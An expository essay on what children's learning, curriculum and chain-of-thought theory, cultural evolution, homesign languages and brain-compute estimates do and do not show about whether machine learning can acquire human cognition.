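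Easy cases help only if they follow the same rule as hard ones. Cornacchia and Mossel describe functions that compute one parity on strings with few ones and a different parity on the rest. A network trained first on the strings with few ones learns nothing it can use on the others. They prove that any curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this type. English questions present a milder version of this problem. "Is the dog hungry?" fits both the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule, so a child who at first heard only short questions would be no closer to choosing between them.

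*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) mentions a result in which an oversized network hindered curriculum learning. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned parities faster if they began with a tenth of the training data. The best schedule spent 90 per cent of training on that tenth. These first examples were no easier than the rest, so some of the benefit people credit to easy examples may come from repeating a few examples many times.

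### One step at a time

A teacher can help far more by revealing the steps that lead to an answer. *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully* (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) uses a simplified version of the American tax rule about who counts as a dependant. One lesson teaches only the idea "my child or my parent" and another "under 19 or in college". Later lessons join earlier ideas with "and" or "or". The examples arrive at random, and the teacher only labels them according to the current idea. Because each idea combines at most two things the learner already has, it can check every possible combination. The learner keeps all the combinations that fit the examples and answers "I don't know" when they disagree.

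In this way, a learner can acquire any rule that a polynomial-size logical circuit can compute. Learning all such rules from their final labels alone is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Parity on 100 bits, for example, takes at most 297 of these lessons, and in each one the learner has fewer than a million candidates to check, instead of 2^100.

Rivest and Sloan also mention an easier method, giving the learner all the intermediate answers with every example. They found it unsatisfying because it requires so much extra help, but it is close to how engineers now train language models on worked solutions, known as chains of thought. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) analysed this method for parity in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. If 64 of 128 positions are hidden, the network receives the parities of 32 pairs, then of 16 groups of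 four, and so on, for 63 labels in all. Each label depends on two earlier items. Errors accumulate slowly. If each step goes wrong once in a thousand times, the final answer is wrong at most 6.3 per cent of the time.

Wies and colleagues prove that a simple network can learn parity with polynomial data and computing if it is also trained on labels for the intermediate steps. With enough of these labels, the same is true of any function that a program can compute in polynomial time. On standard assumptions, no fast method can learn some of these functions from final answers alone. They also cite an experiment in which a language model added eight-digit numbers correctly more than 99 per cent of the time when its training examples included the working, and about 35 per cent of the time when they didn't.

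This supports Guerzhoy's remark that human behaviour may be easy to learn from samples that include the written intermediate steps, which Dr. Ingenia's samples leave out. If every human cognitive computation is tractable, as van Rooij and colleagues allow, then a record of the right intermediate steps would in principle make each one learnable, though nobody has such a record for most of what people do.

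Later proofs extend the result to transformers. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) shows that a transformer can learn parity in a single update when training supplies the correct intermediate steps. The transformer has a built-in operation for computing the parity of two bits, so it has to learn only which bits to combine. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much better guarantee for learning parity with intermediate steps than without them, when the parity depends on every position in the input.

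Worked steps can also confuse a learner. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers two teachers who always reach the same answer by different routes. A learner could easily learn from either teacher alone, but under cryptographic assumptions, learning from a mixture of their solutions can be infeasible. This can happen even if the learner knows who wrote each solution, because it may be unable to predict whose method will work on a new question. Learning becomes feasible if the learner can choose which teacher to ask about which question.

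In all these results, the teacher has to know a suitable series of steps, so somebody must have found it first. The learner's task becomes easy because the teacher supplies steps that would otherwise take a long search to find.

### What children make of a lesson

Infants may be ready to learn from whatever lessons they get, even though parents don't plan those lessons by minimising a teaching dimension. *Natural pedagogy* (2009), by the psychologists Csibra and Gergely, proposes that when infants notice from signals such as eye contact or their own name that someone is addressing them, they expect that person to be referring to something and take what they learn as general knowledge about a kind of thing. In an experiment that Shafto and colleagues cite, an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container and then, in plain view, under another. Ten-month-olds often keep searching under the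 first container in this task, but they did so less when the adult hadn't used such signals, perhaps because they hadn't taken the earlier hidings as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

Critics doubt that the signals are special. Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, found that six-month-olds follow an adult's gaze after anything that grabs their attention, whether or not the adult is communicating with them. *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues* (2018) reached a similar conclusion. Eye contact may work simply because babies find it interesting. However, these experiments tested only where infants look, not what they conclude from what they see.

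In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy with four hidden functions to study what children conclude from teaching. The experimenter told some children she would show them how the toy worked, then pulled a tube that squeaked. With others, she did the same but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her pull the tube apparently by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

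| What the child saw | Time playing | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| An accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The taught children behaved like the learner with the two-button toy, apparently assuming that the teacher would have shown them anything else the toy did. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison, because it used the same words and eye contact but gave the child a reason to think that more was coming. Attention alone doesn't easily explain the results of a second experiment, in which children also explored less after overhearing a lesson to another child, but not after overhearing one to an adult, who might need to know different things.

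Preschoolers can make the inference that, in theory, shortens lessons. It spared them some fruitless exploration, but because this lesson was incomplete, they also found about half a function fewer on average.

### Simple speech and starting small

Adults often speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences with exaggerated pitch. A text model gains little from the wording alone, even though such speech looks like a curriculum for language. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes a study in which training on speech to children did not consistently improve grammar in English, French or German. In another study, of German, fragmentary sentences helped models learn words, while complex ones helped them learn syntax. Pitch and pauses may still help an infant pick out words, which these models don't have to do.

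Adults in some societies do much less of this. Tsimane children hear very little speech addressed to them and still learn to talk. The anthropologist David Lancy argues that deliberate teaching is uncommon in many small-scale societies, where children mostly watch and join in. Barry Hewlett and his colleagues filmed Aka foragers in central Africa and found adults teaching infants, but in brief acts such as showing how to use a tool. Estimates of how much teaching children get therefore depend partly on whether such brief help counts as teaching.

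The idea that order helps with grammar owes much to a 1993 experiment by Jeffrey Elman. He trained a small neural network on an artificial language with clauses inside clauses, giving it one word at a time. The network failed when it got the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when simple ones came first. It also succeeded on the full range if its memory was short at first and grew during training, much as a child's does.

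Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried to confirm this in 1999 and found the reverse. Their networks learned well from the full language, and starting with simple sentences gave no advantage and often did harm, especially when the language had realistic restrictions on which words go together. They attributed Elman's original failure partly to how he had set up the network, including its very small starting weights. Holding back complex sentences deprives a network of the evidence they contain about complex grammar.

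Entrants in the BabyLM competition have since tested many curricula. Bazin and colleagues note that one aim of the competition is to find out which features of a child's situation make language learning efficient. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) lists entries that sorted the training text by sentence length, complexity, variety of vocabulary or difficulty of the source. Warstadt and colleagues reported that the curricula in the first round were mostly unsuccessful, though a few produced modest gains.

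*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning* beat random order by sorting examples according to their estimated effect on a model during training. Parents could not do this, because it requires measuring how each sentence changes the learner. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track changed which words it hid from the model as training went on. This changed the exercise rather than the order of the text, and the entry barely beat the previous year's design. The change that helped Edman and Fraser's 2026 entry most was joining short fragments into longer passages, which does not amount to starting small.

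None of this comes close to the enormous savings in the proofs about parity. One reason may be that ordinary text already contains plenty of short, simple sentences, so a learner can pick up the easy patterns first without anyone sorting the text. Another is that sorting sentences doesn't reveal any intermediate steps. Adults don't reveal them to a toddler either, since they don't label the clauses in what they say or show her how to turn "The dog that is in the corner is hungry" into a question.

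School lessons come closer to the theory. A child who learns long division practises one part at a time and sees every step written out, and few people would invent the method alone. Here the teacher may well supply what makes learning feasible, and anyone who cites arithmetic in an existence argument has to count the work of inventing the method. But the argument relies mainly on abilities such as talking and understanding other people, which children also acquire where nobody goes to school. For those abilities, the evidence shows that children get more out of a demonstration, but not that lessons make an infeasible problem feasible.

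## What culture adds

People had to invent long division, number words and writing before any child could learn them, and the same is true of most of what adults know how to do. Culture may also have made language easier for children to learn, because each generation keeps the parts of a language that it can learn and loses the rest.

### Discoveries that children inherit

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares human culture to a ratchet, because people keep an improvement until someone improves on it. *Studying Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2008) defines cumulative cultural evolution in the same way. A later review, *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, describes laboratory experiments on this process. In one, experimenters kept replacing members of four-person groups that built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay,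 and the towers grew taller. In another, newcomers who could watch five predecessors made much more progress on tasks such as tying complex knots than those who could watch only one.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success as a species more to accumulated cultural knowledge than to individual intelligence. He cites explorers who died where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful without careful preparation. Local people knew how to prepare it, but the explorers skipped some of the steps and wasted away while eating large amounts of it.

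Nobody knows how much work the great discoveries took, but a crude upper limit for each is the total time that all people had lived before it was made. The populations in this table are round guesses.

| Discovery | Period counted | Years | Average population | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number words | First modern humans to the oldest possible tally marks | 260,000 | 1 million | 260 billion |
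| Writing | Those marks to the first scripts | 35,000 | 4 million | 140 billion |
| Calculus | First scripts to the 1680s | 5,000 | 140 million | 700 billion |

The first row is the least certain, since notches on an old bone may not be a count, and spoken number words leave no trace. The totals are also far too high, because nearly all of these people were working on other things. A student now completes a first course in calculus in one year, whereas developing calculus took about two million person-years if 1,000 people at a time worked seriously on mathematics between Euclid and Newton.

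At 10^15 FLOP a second per brain, two million person-years come to about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, and all three rows together come to about 3.5 × 10^34. Even the larger figure is less than a millionth of Cotra's estimate for evolution. Inherited discoveries therefore account for a large part of the computation needed to produce a mathematician, but a small part of any total that includes the evolution of the brain. These discoveries also don't seem to have depended on rare luck. People invented writing independently in Mesopotamia, China and Central America, and Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, within about ten years of one another, from much the same inherited mathematics.

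### Words as hints

In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (2012) suggests why a person working alone might never make such discoveries, however long she tried. He supposes that a brain learns as a neural network does, by many small adjustments, and so tends to get stuck where no small change helps. Abstract concepts are the hardest to reach because they depend on several layers of simpler ones that nobody has labelled. If two people look at the same scene and one says what is in it, the other gets a hint about what her own higher layers should represent.

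Culture lets a whole population search for better ideas. People start from different places, the better ideas spread, and anyone can combine ideas that others found separately. Bengio argues that combining ideas could speed up the search exponentially if people could improve each part independently. He admits that in practice ideas depend on one another. Sexual reproduction faces the same difficulty when genes work only in combination.

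His evidence comes from artificial networks, which he and Çağlar Gülçehre tested on pictures of three shapes, each possibly rotated or enlarged. The task was to determine whether all three shapes were the same. Generic networks did no better than guessing. A network first trained to identify the shapes, using labels for each, had an error rate of 6.7 per cent.

In *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, Ramapuram and Webb (2018) later cut the error to 1 per cent with a small generic network and no hints, using the same amount of data and newer training methods. Even a copy of the original network began to improve after more than 1,000 passes through the data, so it had been slow rather than permanently stuck. On a harder puzzle, in which every symbol in a picture needs a matching partner, none of the standard networks they tried got above 92 per cent accuracy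 after 100 million examples, while a practised person made one mistake in a hundred. How much a learner needs hints therefore depends on how it learns. Nobody has shown that brains get stuck where the networks of 2012 did.

### Languages that fit their learners

Iterated learning is the process of learning a behaviour by watching somebody who learned it the same way. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, studied it with students and an invented "alien" language. The language had labels for 27 pictures, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first labels were random and had two to four syllables. A student studied the labels of 14 pictures and then had to label all 27. Her answers became the language for the next student, who again saw only about half of the labels. No student knew that the labels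 came from another person.

In four chains of ten students, the languages became much easier to pass on. Towards the end of some chains, a student reproduced every label exactly, including those she had never seen. This was possible because the languages had become vague, shrinking from 27 words to between two and five. In one of them, *tuge* came to mean anything that moved sideways and *poi* anything that moved in a spiral.

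Kirby and his colleagues then ran four more chains in which they blocked this route. Whenever a student had used one word for several pictures, the next student saw it with only one of them. These languages ended with between 12 and 23 words and still became easier to learn. In one chain the words developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement. Such a language needs only nine parts to name 27 pictures. A random set of 14 pictures will include all nine features more than 99 times in 100, so a student who had learned the parts from them could work out the other 13 words, which would be impossible to guess if the labels were random.

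The students already spoke a human language and may have carried its habits into the experiments. Kirby and colleagues reply that this can't explain why the two experiments produced different kinds of structure. In a related study, *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked people only to recall sequences, without words or meanings. The sequences still came to share statistical properties with language as they passed from person to person.

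Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains end up. Their learners share a prior P(h) over languages. Each hears some utterances d, uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each language is, and adopts one at random with that probability. Suppose that the previous speaker's language is already a random draw from the prior. The chance that the next learner adopts language h is then

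Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over everything she might hear. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all the things a speaker of h might say add up to one. The prior therefore reproduces itself. As long as learners can eventually get from any language to any other, the chain approaches the prior from every starting point.

For example, suppose the learners favour language A over language B by 60 to 40, and each hears one utterance that points to the previous speaker's language nine times in ten. If the chain starts with a speaker of B, the chance that a learner speaks A is 22 per cent in the first generation, 36 in the second, 54 in the fifth and 59 in the tenth. Hearing more utterances slows the approach to 60 per cent but doesn't change that limit.

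The result depends on how learners choose. If they always adopt the most probable language, a slight preference can have as much effect as a strong one, and the amount they hear affects the outcome. In the basic proof, each learner also has a single teacher, though Griffiths and Kalish extend it to a large population in which everyone learns from one random member. Learners who hear several people can end up with languages that reflect more than their prior.

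### A target that is far from arbitrary

In *Language as shaped by the brain*, Christiansen and Chater (2008) argue that language adapted to the brain through this kind of process, because people pass on the forms that are easy to learn, say and understand. This would explain why children guess the rules of their language surprisingly well. The usual explanation is that the brain adapted to language and grammar is innate.

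Christiansen and Chater also doubt that evolution could have put arbitrary grammatical rules into the genome. In "John sees him", for example, "him" can't be John, and linguists have found no practical reason for that. The psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom compared such rules to the settings of a modem, which can be anything as long as both ends agree. Christiansen and Chater answer that separate groups of people would settle on different rules, as separate teams of engineers do without a common standard, and that languages change too quickly for genes to adapt to them. This is a good argument against genes for arbitrary conventions, but it doesn't exclude genes for features that are useful in every language. Christiansen and Chater also still have to explain the rule about "him" by general habits of thought.

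Chater and Christiansen (2010) consider learning to coordinate with other people dramatically easier than learning about nature. A physicist's guess can be wrong even if it is natural and everybody shares it. But if everyone assumes that a new word names a whole animal rather than its left ear, a child who assumes the same is right. In Sloutsky's (2010) summary of the idea, learners only have to make the same guesses as everyone else, and they have the same biases to guide them.

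As with any prior, the saving depends on how strongly those biases favour the local language. Learners with no preferences would pass on languages as arbitrary as the ones they started with. Human languages are not a random draw from all possible codes, so children's success with them is weak evidence that children could learn an arbitrary code. But the existence argument requires only that children can learn the languages people actually speak, and their success is good evidence of that.

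### Searching every possible lexicon

The proof about priors doesn't account for how much computation the learner needs. In *Why is scaling up models of language evolution hard?* (2021), Woensdregt, Spike and colleagues, who again include Iris van Rooij, object that learners of this type couldn't do the computation for a vocabulary of realistic size. In their model, a language is a table of which words can refer to which things, and the learner has to find the most probable table. With 50 words and 25 things, there are 2^(50 × 25) possible tables, or about 10^376. They prove that finding the most probable one is NP-hard even if the learner has heard only one word and can quickly calculate her bias and how likely a speaker is to use each word.

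A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a search hard, as error-free parity shows. Suppose each of the 25 things has one name, and knowing one name tells the learner nothing about the others. There are about 3 × 10^42 possible vocabularies, but she can choose the best of 50 names for each thing separately, which takes 1,250 comparisons. The hard cases must therefore be ones where the biases or the speakers' habits make the choices of name depend on one another across the whole table. The theorem allows any bias and any speaker that are quick to calculate, whether or not a human could have them.

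It also considers one generation at a time, which leaves out the main point of iterated learning. A child hears a language that her parents and grandparents were able to learn when they were children. Any part that took longer than a childhood to learn would already have dropped out of the language.

Woensdregt and colleagues accept that language evolved, and infer that the models lack some constraint. They want researchers to identify that constraint and prove that it makes learning tractable. This is a reasonable demand, but nobody has met it for a whole human language.

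Van Trijp (2022), in *On Scaling and Models of Language Evolution*, replies that learners needn't compare whole languages. In his simulation, ten agents had to agree on names for 25 objects. Two agents at a time looked at a few objects, and one named an object while the other guessed which it was. After each attempt, they raised the scores of words that had worked and lowered those of competing words, usually adjusting about three scores. The agents introduced about 125 words, but they understood each other after some 400 conversations each and soon settled on 25 words. A run took seconds. Other researchers have simulated up to 100,000 agents and proved that the basic version of this naming game always reaches agreement.

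These agents show that a community can build a shared vocabulary without finding the most probable language, which is the problem the theorem describes. Their success therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. But the speaker points to the right object after a mistake, and the Bayesian learner gets no such help. Agreeing on 25 names is also much simpler than agreeing on a grammar, though van Trijp cites similar experiments with grammatical structures.

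### Growing up without an inherited language

*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* raises the question of whether languages become more learnable on a sensible timescale outside simulations. Some deaf children provide an answer, because they have a human brain and a human family but grow up without a language they can perceive.

Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign usually invent gestures, called homesign. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that these children string gestures together in a consistent order, often with the thing acted on before the action. The children also ask questions and refer to things that aren't present. Their mothers' gestures show much less of this structure, and the gestures of homesigners in the United States and Taiwan were more like each other than like those of the children's own mothers. A child can begin to build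 a grammar with hardly any model to copy, but no homesigner on record has produced a full language alone.

Deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another until special schools in Managua brought several hundred of them together from the late 1970s. The teachers concentrated on Spanish, with little success, but the pupils developed a common sign language in the playground and on the buses. Ann Senghas and her colleagues compared people who had joined before 1984 with those who joined later. When they described a cat rolling down a street, the earlier group mostly showed the rolling and the descent in one movement, as hearing Nicaraguans do when they gesture. The later groups, who had learned the language as young children from older pupils, mostly used one sign for rolling and another for going down. They had broken the event into reusable pieces, much as the students' alien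 words acquired parts.

If 400 pupils spent ten years creating the core of a grammar, it took 4,000 person-years, far less than any plausible estimate for calculus. Given human brains, a community can apparently do this within a generation. Critics of the existence argument therefore can't attribute grammar to thousands of years of cultural search, though they can still attribute it to the evolution of the brain.

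Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues (2011) studied four adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had jobs and handled money. When asked to lay out as many objects as they saw, they were reliable up to three and only approximately right for larger numbers. They lived among people who counted, but without number words they had not worked out how to count exactly.

Understanding that other people can be mistaken seems to depend partly on language too. Pyers and Senghas (2009) used a picture task about a person who doesn't know that something has moved. Many of the first Nicaraguan signers, by then in their twenties, failed it, although hearing children usually pass such tasks by about five. These signers also had few signs for thinking and knowing. Over the next two years, some learned more of these signs and began to pass. The groups were small, but the result suggests that vocabulary developed by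 other signers helped them understand mistaken beliefs when years of living among people had not been enough.

Learning a language late doesn't make up for the years without one. Elissa Newport tested deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those who started after age 12 had mastered its basic word order, but they made many more errors with the internal structure of signs than people who had signed from birth. Rachel Mayberry separated the effect of starting late from that of having no earlier language. People who had lost their hearing after learning to speak became good signers even when they began late, while people deaf from birth who began at a similar age, with little language before it, did much worse. The second group had often also had less schooling and been more isolated, so the lack of language may not be the only cause. For people who learned their first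 language late, a human brain and decades of good examples were still not enough to learn the whole grammar, so children's ability to learn a language from a few years of data depends on getting those data early.

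## What human learning shows about machine learning

People usually make the existence argument in order to say something about machines, but children, Nicaraguan signers and octopuses are evidence about living things. The argument can support three conclusions, each of which needs an extra premise:

| Conclusion | Extra premise it needs |
|---|---|
| Some physical process acquires human cognition | People are physical, and they acquire at least part of their cognition |
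| Some feasible algorithm acquires it | A computer can carry out the same steps, and someone can afford the total cost, including whatever evolution contributed |
| The machine-learning methods now in use acquire it | These methods can represent the result and can find it with the data and computing that engineers have |

Few people in this dispute deny that a physical process produces human cognition. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a machine with a mind is possible in principle, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are too, to make the point that something possible in principle may not be feasible in practice.

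### From a physical process to an algorithm

Roger Penrose rejects the premise that a computer could carry out the same steps. He starts from Gödel's proof that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statement. Penrose holds that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so no such set of rules describes how she thinks. He suspects that brains exploit unknown physics. The usual reply is that she can see this only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about the rules of her own mind.

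If Penrose is right, children's success is no evidence about what computers can learn. But it would still show that a physical process can acquire cognition, and an engineer could try to build a device that uses the same physics. Guerzhoy distinguishes Penrose's view from the claim that producing language is not a computational process at all, which would also prevent us from drawing conclusions about computers from children's success.

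A computer might also be able to imitate a brain, but only with an impractical amount of computation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the speed required. One is to add up the computation needed to model the brain's parts. For example, if 10^14 connections each pass on one signal a second, and modelling a signal takes ten operations, the total is 10^15 FLOP a second. Carlsmith finds estimates of this type between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP a second plausible, and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough.

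Another method uses the physical limit on erasing information, which at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this method conclusive, but gives less than a 10 per cent chance that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 FLOP a second. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on any of this.

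### A lifetime in FLOPs

A person aged about 32 has lived for 10^9 seconds. If her brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, it has performed the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP in that time. The table shows how this total changes with the assumed speed and compares it with a training run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the largest reported by late 2026.

| Assumed speed, FLOP per second | First five years | 32 years | 32-year lifetimes in a run of 10^27 FLOP |
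|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.6 × 10^21 | 10^22 | 100,000 |
| 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 10 |
| 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 10^30 | 0.001 |

The figure for the largest run comes from the *New York Times*, which put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 calculations, up from 1.8 × 10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018 (reported by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). In an undated summary, the research institute Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run it lists, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

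Companies seldom publish these numbers, and Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the company's largest models could still have used more.

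On the middle estimate of the brain's speed, the largest training runs use as much computing as several hundred human lifetimes, and most recent Claude models use less than a hundred lifetimes' worth. On the estimate of 10^17, those Claude models use less than one lifetime's worth. The claim that machines need far more computing than people depends on the lower part of a very uncertain range of estimates.

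Carlsmith's estimates are also for a computer that already has the right software, and he notes that training a system usually takes much more computing than using it once. One image-recognition network needed about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but 10^19 to train. A brain learns while it runs, so the lifetime total includes what a person learns after birth. If someone supplied an accurate program for a newborn's brain, running it to adulthood would take about 10^24 FLOP on the middle estimate, plus whatever was needed to provide an environment for it to learn in. Several companies could afford that much computing, but they don't have the program.

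### A lifetime, evolution or both

Researchers disagree about which part of human history a training run corresponds to. Some compare it to a lifetime, because a single network adjusts its connections in response to experience, as a child's brain does. By that comparison, machines learn poorly. They use up to a million times as many words as a five-year-old has heard and, on the middle estimate, hundreds of times as much computing as an adult's brain has done.

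On the other view, training also has to substitute for evolution, because the network starts with random connections and must acquire everything a newborn already has. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, as a crude but practical substitute for evolution. A human lifetime of learning would then correspond to what the model learns later, for instance when it picks up a new task from examples in a conversation. A training run of 10^27 FLOP uses one hundred-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10^41 FLOP.

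Training might also combine the roles of evolution and childhood learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes pretraining as the first of two stages. In the second, reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. These stages correspond poorly to evolution and childhood, however, because pretraining passes on much more than evolution does. Evolution passes on a 775-megabyte genome from which each brain has to grow, whereas pretraining passes on the whole network. A network with a trillion adjustable numbers at 16 bits each would take up about 2,600 times as much storage as the genome. Pretraining also gives a model factual knowledge that newborns lack, such as the capital of Peru.

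The researchers who design the networks also do part of evolution's work, searching for a better starting point by trying out designs and learning methods and keeping the ones that work. Ritchie treats the resulting know-how and computing as separate causes of progress in AI, and McCandlish credits many recent gains to better algorithms. The FLOP count for a single run leaves out this search. Nobody has a reliable total for it, but even a million runs of GPT-6 Astra's size would come to 10^33 FLOP, far below Cotra's figure.

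The amount of computing in a human lifetime is enough for a learner that starts with a newborn's brain, and the amount in evolution was enough for natural selection starting with very simple animals. A machine that starts from a different point and learns in a different way could need less than the lifetime total or more than the evolutionary total, so an engineer cannot use either one to determine how much computing a machine will need.

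### Four differences between children and trained networks

The disagreement about evolution is about the starting point. A child begins with an evolved brain, while a network begins with random numbers. Unless training can make up the difference, a child's success doesn't show that today's methods can work. Designers narrow the difference somewhat by building assumptions into the network before training, such as the rule that a shape is the same shape wherever it appears.

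Human text also gives a model some of what people get from evolution and culture. Every sentence comes from an evolved brain, and many sentences record what earlier generations discovered, so a model trained on them doesn't have to invent number words or calculus. The languages it learns have also adapted to be learnable by humans, though a network shares only some human learning biases.

But it may be hard to work back from what people write to the brains that produced it. If part of the human endowment resembles the hidden subset in the noisy parity problem, no known method could recover it from people's answers alone in a reasonable time. Written intermediate steps would remove this difficulty. Some text, such as proofs and worked solutions, includes them, but people don't write down the steps by which they recognise a face.

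Human text weakens the objection that machines lack an evolved starting point, but it also limits what a machine's success would prove. If a model acquired human cognition from text, that would show only that learning it is feasible for a learner with access to people who already have it.

Critics also point to **interaction**, since a child can push a cup and see it fall, while a model in pretraining reads a fixed record. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that language models can't reason about interventions. Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim about what the models can learn, because Pearl gives no argument that a network couldn't represent such reasoning. Text is full of reports of what happened when somebody changed something, and a learner can benefit from another's experiments, as the networks trained on toddlers' recordings did. However, those reports cover what their writers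 wanted to know, which may not be what the model needs to learn.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and gets a score for each. A computer can run a program the model has written or check its proof, so the model can get millions of scores quickly. For other skills, such as comforting a friend, good scores take longer to get and are less reliable. A single score for a long attempt also gives little information about which step was wrong, much as an animal's fitness doesn't show which of its genes helped.

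The third difference is the **learning rule**. Engineers train networks by gradient descent, and neuroscientists don't know whether the brain does anything equivalent. This could matter a great deal, because a problem can be feasible for some algorithm but infeasible for the one engineers use. For example, parity is easy to learn from random, correctly labelled strings by Gaussian elimination, but not by standard gradient methods.

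People are bad at parity too, so there is little reason to think that the brain's learning rule has an advantage there. There is also little reason to think that networks can't represent what brains do. Guerzhoy contrasts networks with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding ones and so cannot add two integers of arbitrary length. Mathematical results suggest that large enough networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the remaining question is whether training finds them. Guerzhoy concludes that a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments come down to this question, including some that seem to be about something else.

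A child acquires human abilities, while a model in pretraining learns to predict what people write. Van Rooij and colleagues call the results of such imitation "decoys", and success at imitation does not by itself show that a system has the abilities it imitates. But prediction can also demand more than people can do. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example, a page shows a scrambled string followed by the original text. The author scrambled the text instantly with a standard program, but a perfect predictor would have to unscramble it, which nobody can feasibly do. A model could therefore fail at perfect imitation and still have every ability of the people whose writing it predicts. Reinforcement learning moves training further from imitation, because it can reward a correct answer that no person would have given.

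What the models can do is also evidence about current methods, whether or not their training resembles childhood. They hold conversations, write software and solve science problems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in *The Epoch Brief* in which one model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone builds a human-level language system, they will probably demonstrate it before anyone formally proves that it is human-level, or even that such a system is possible.
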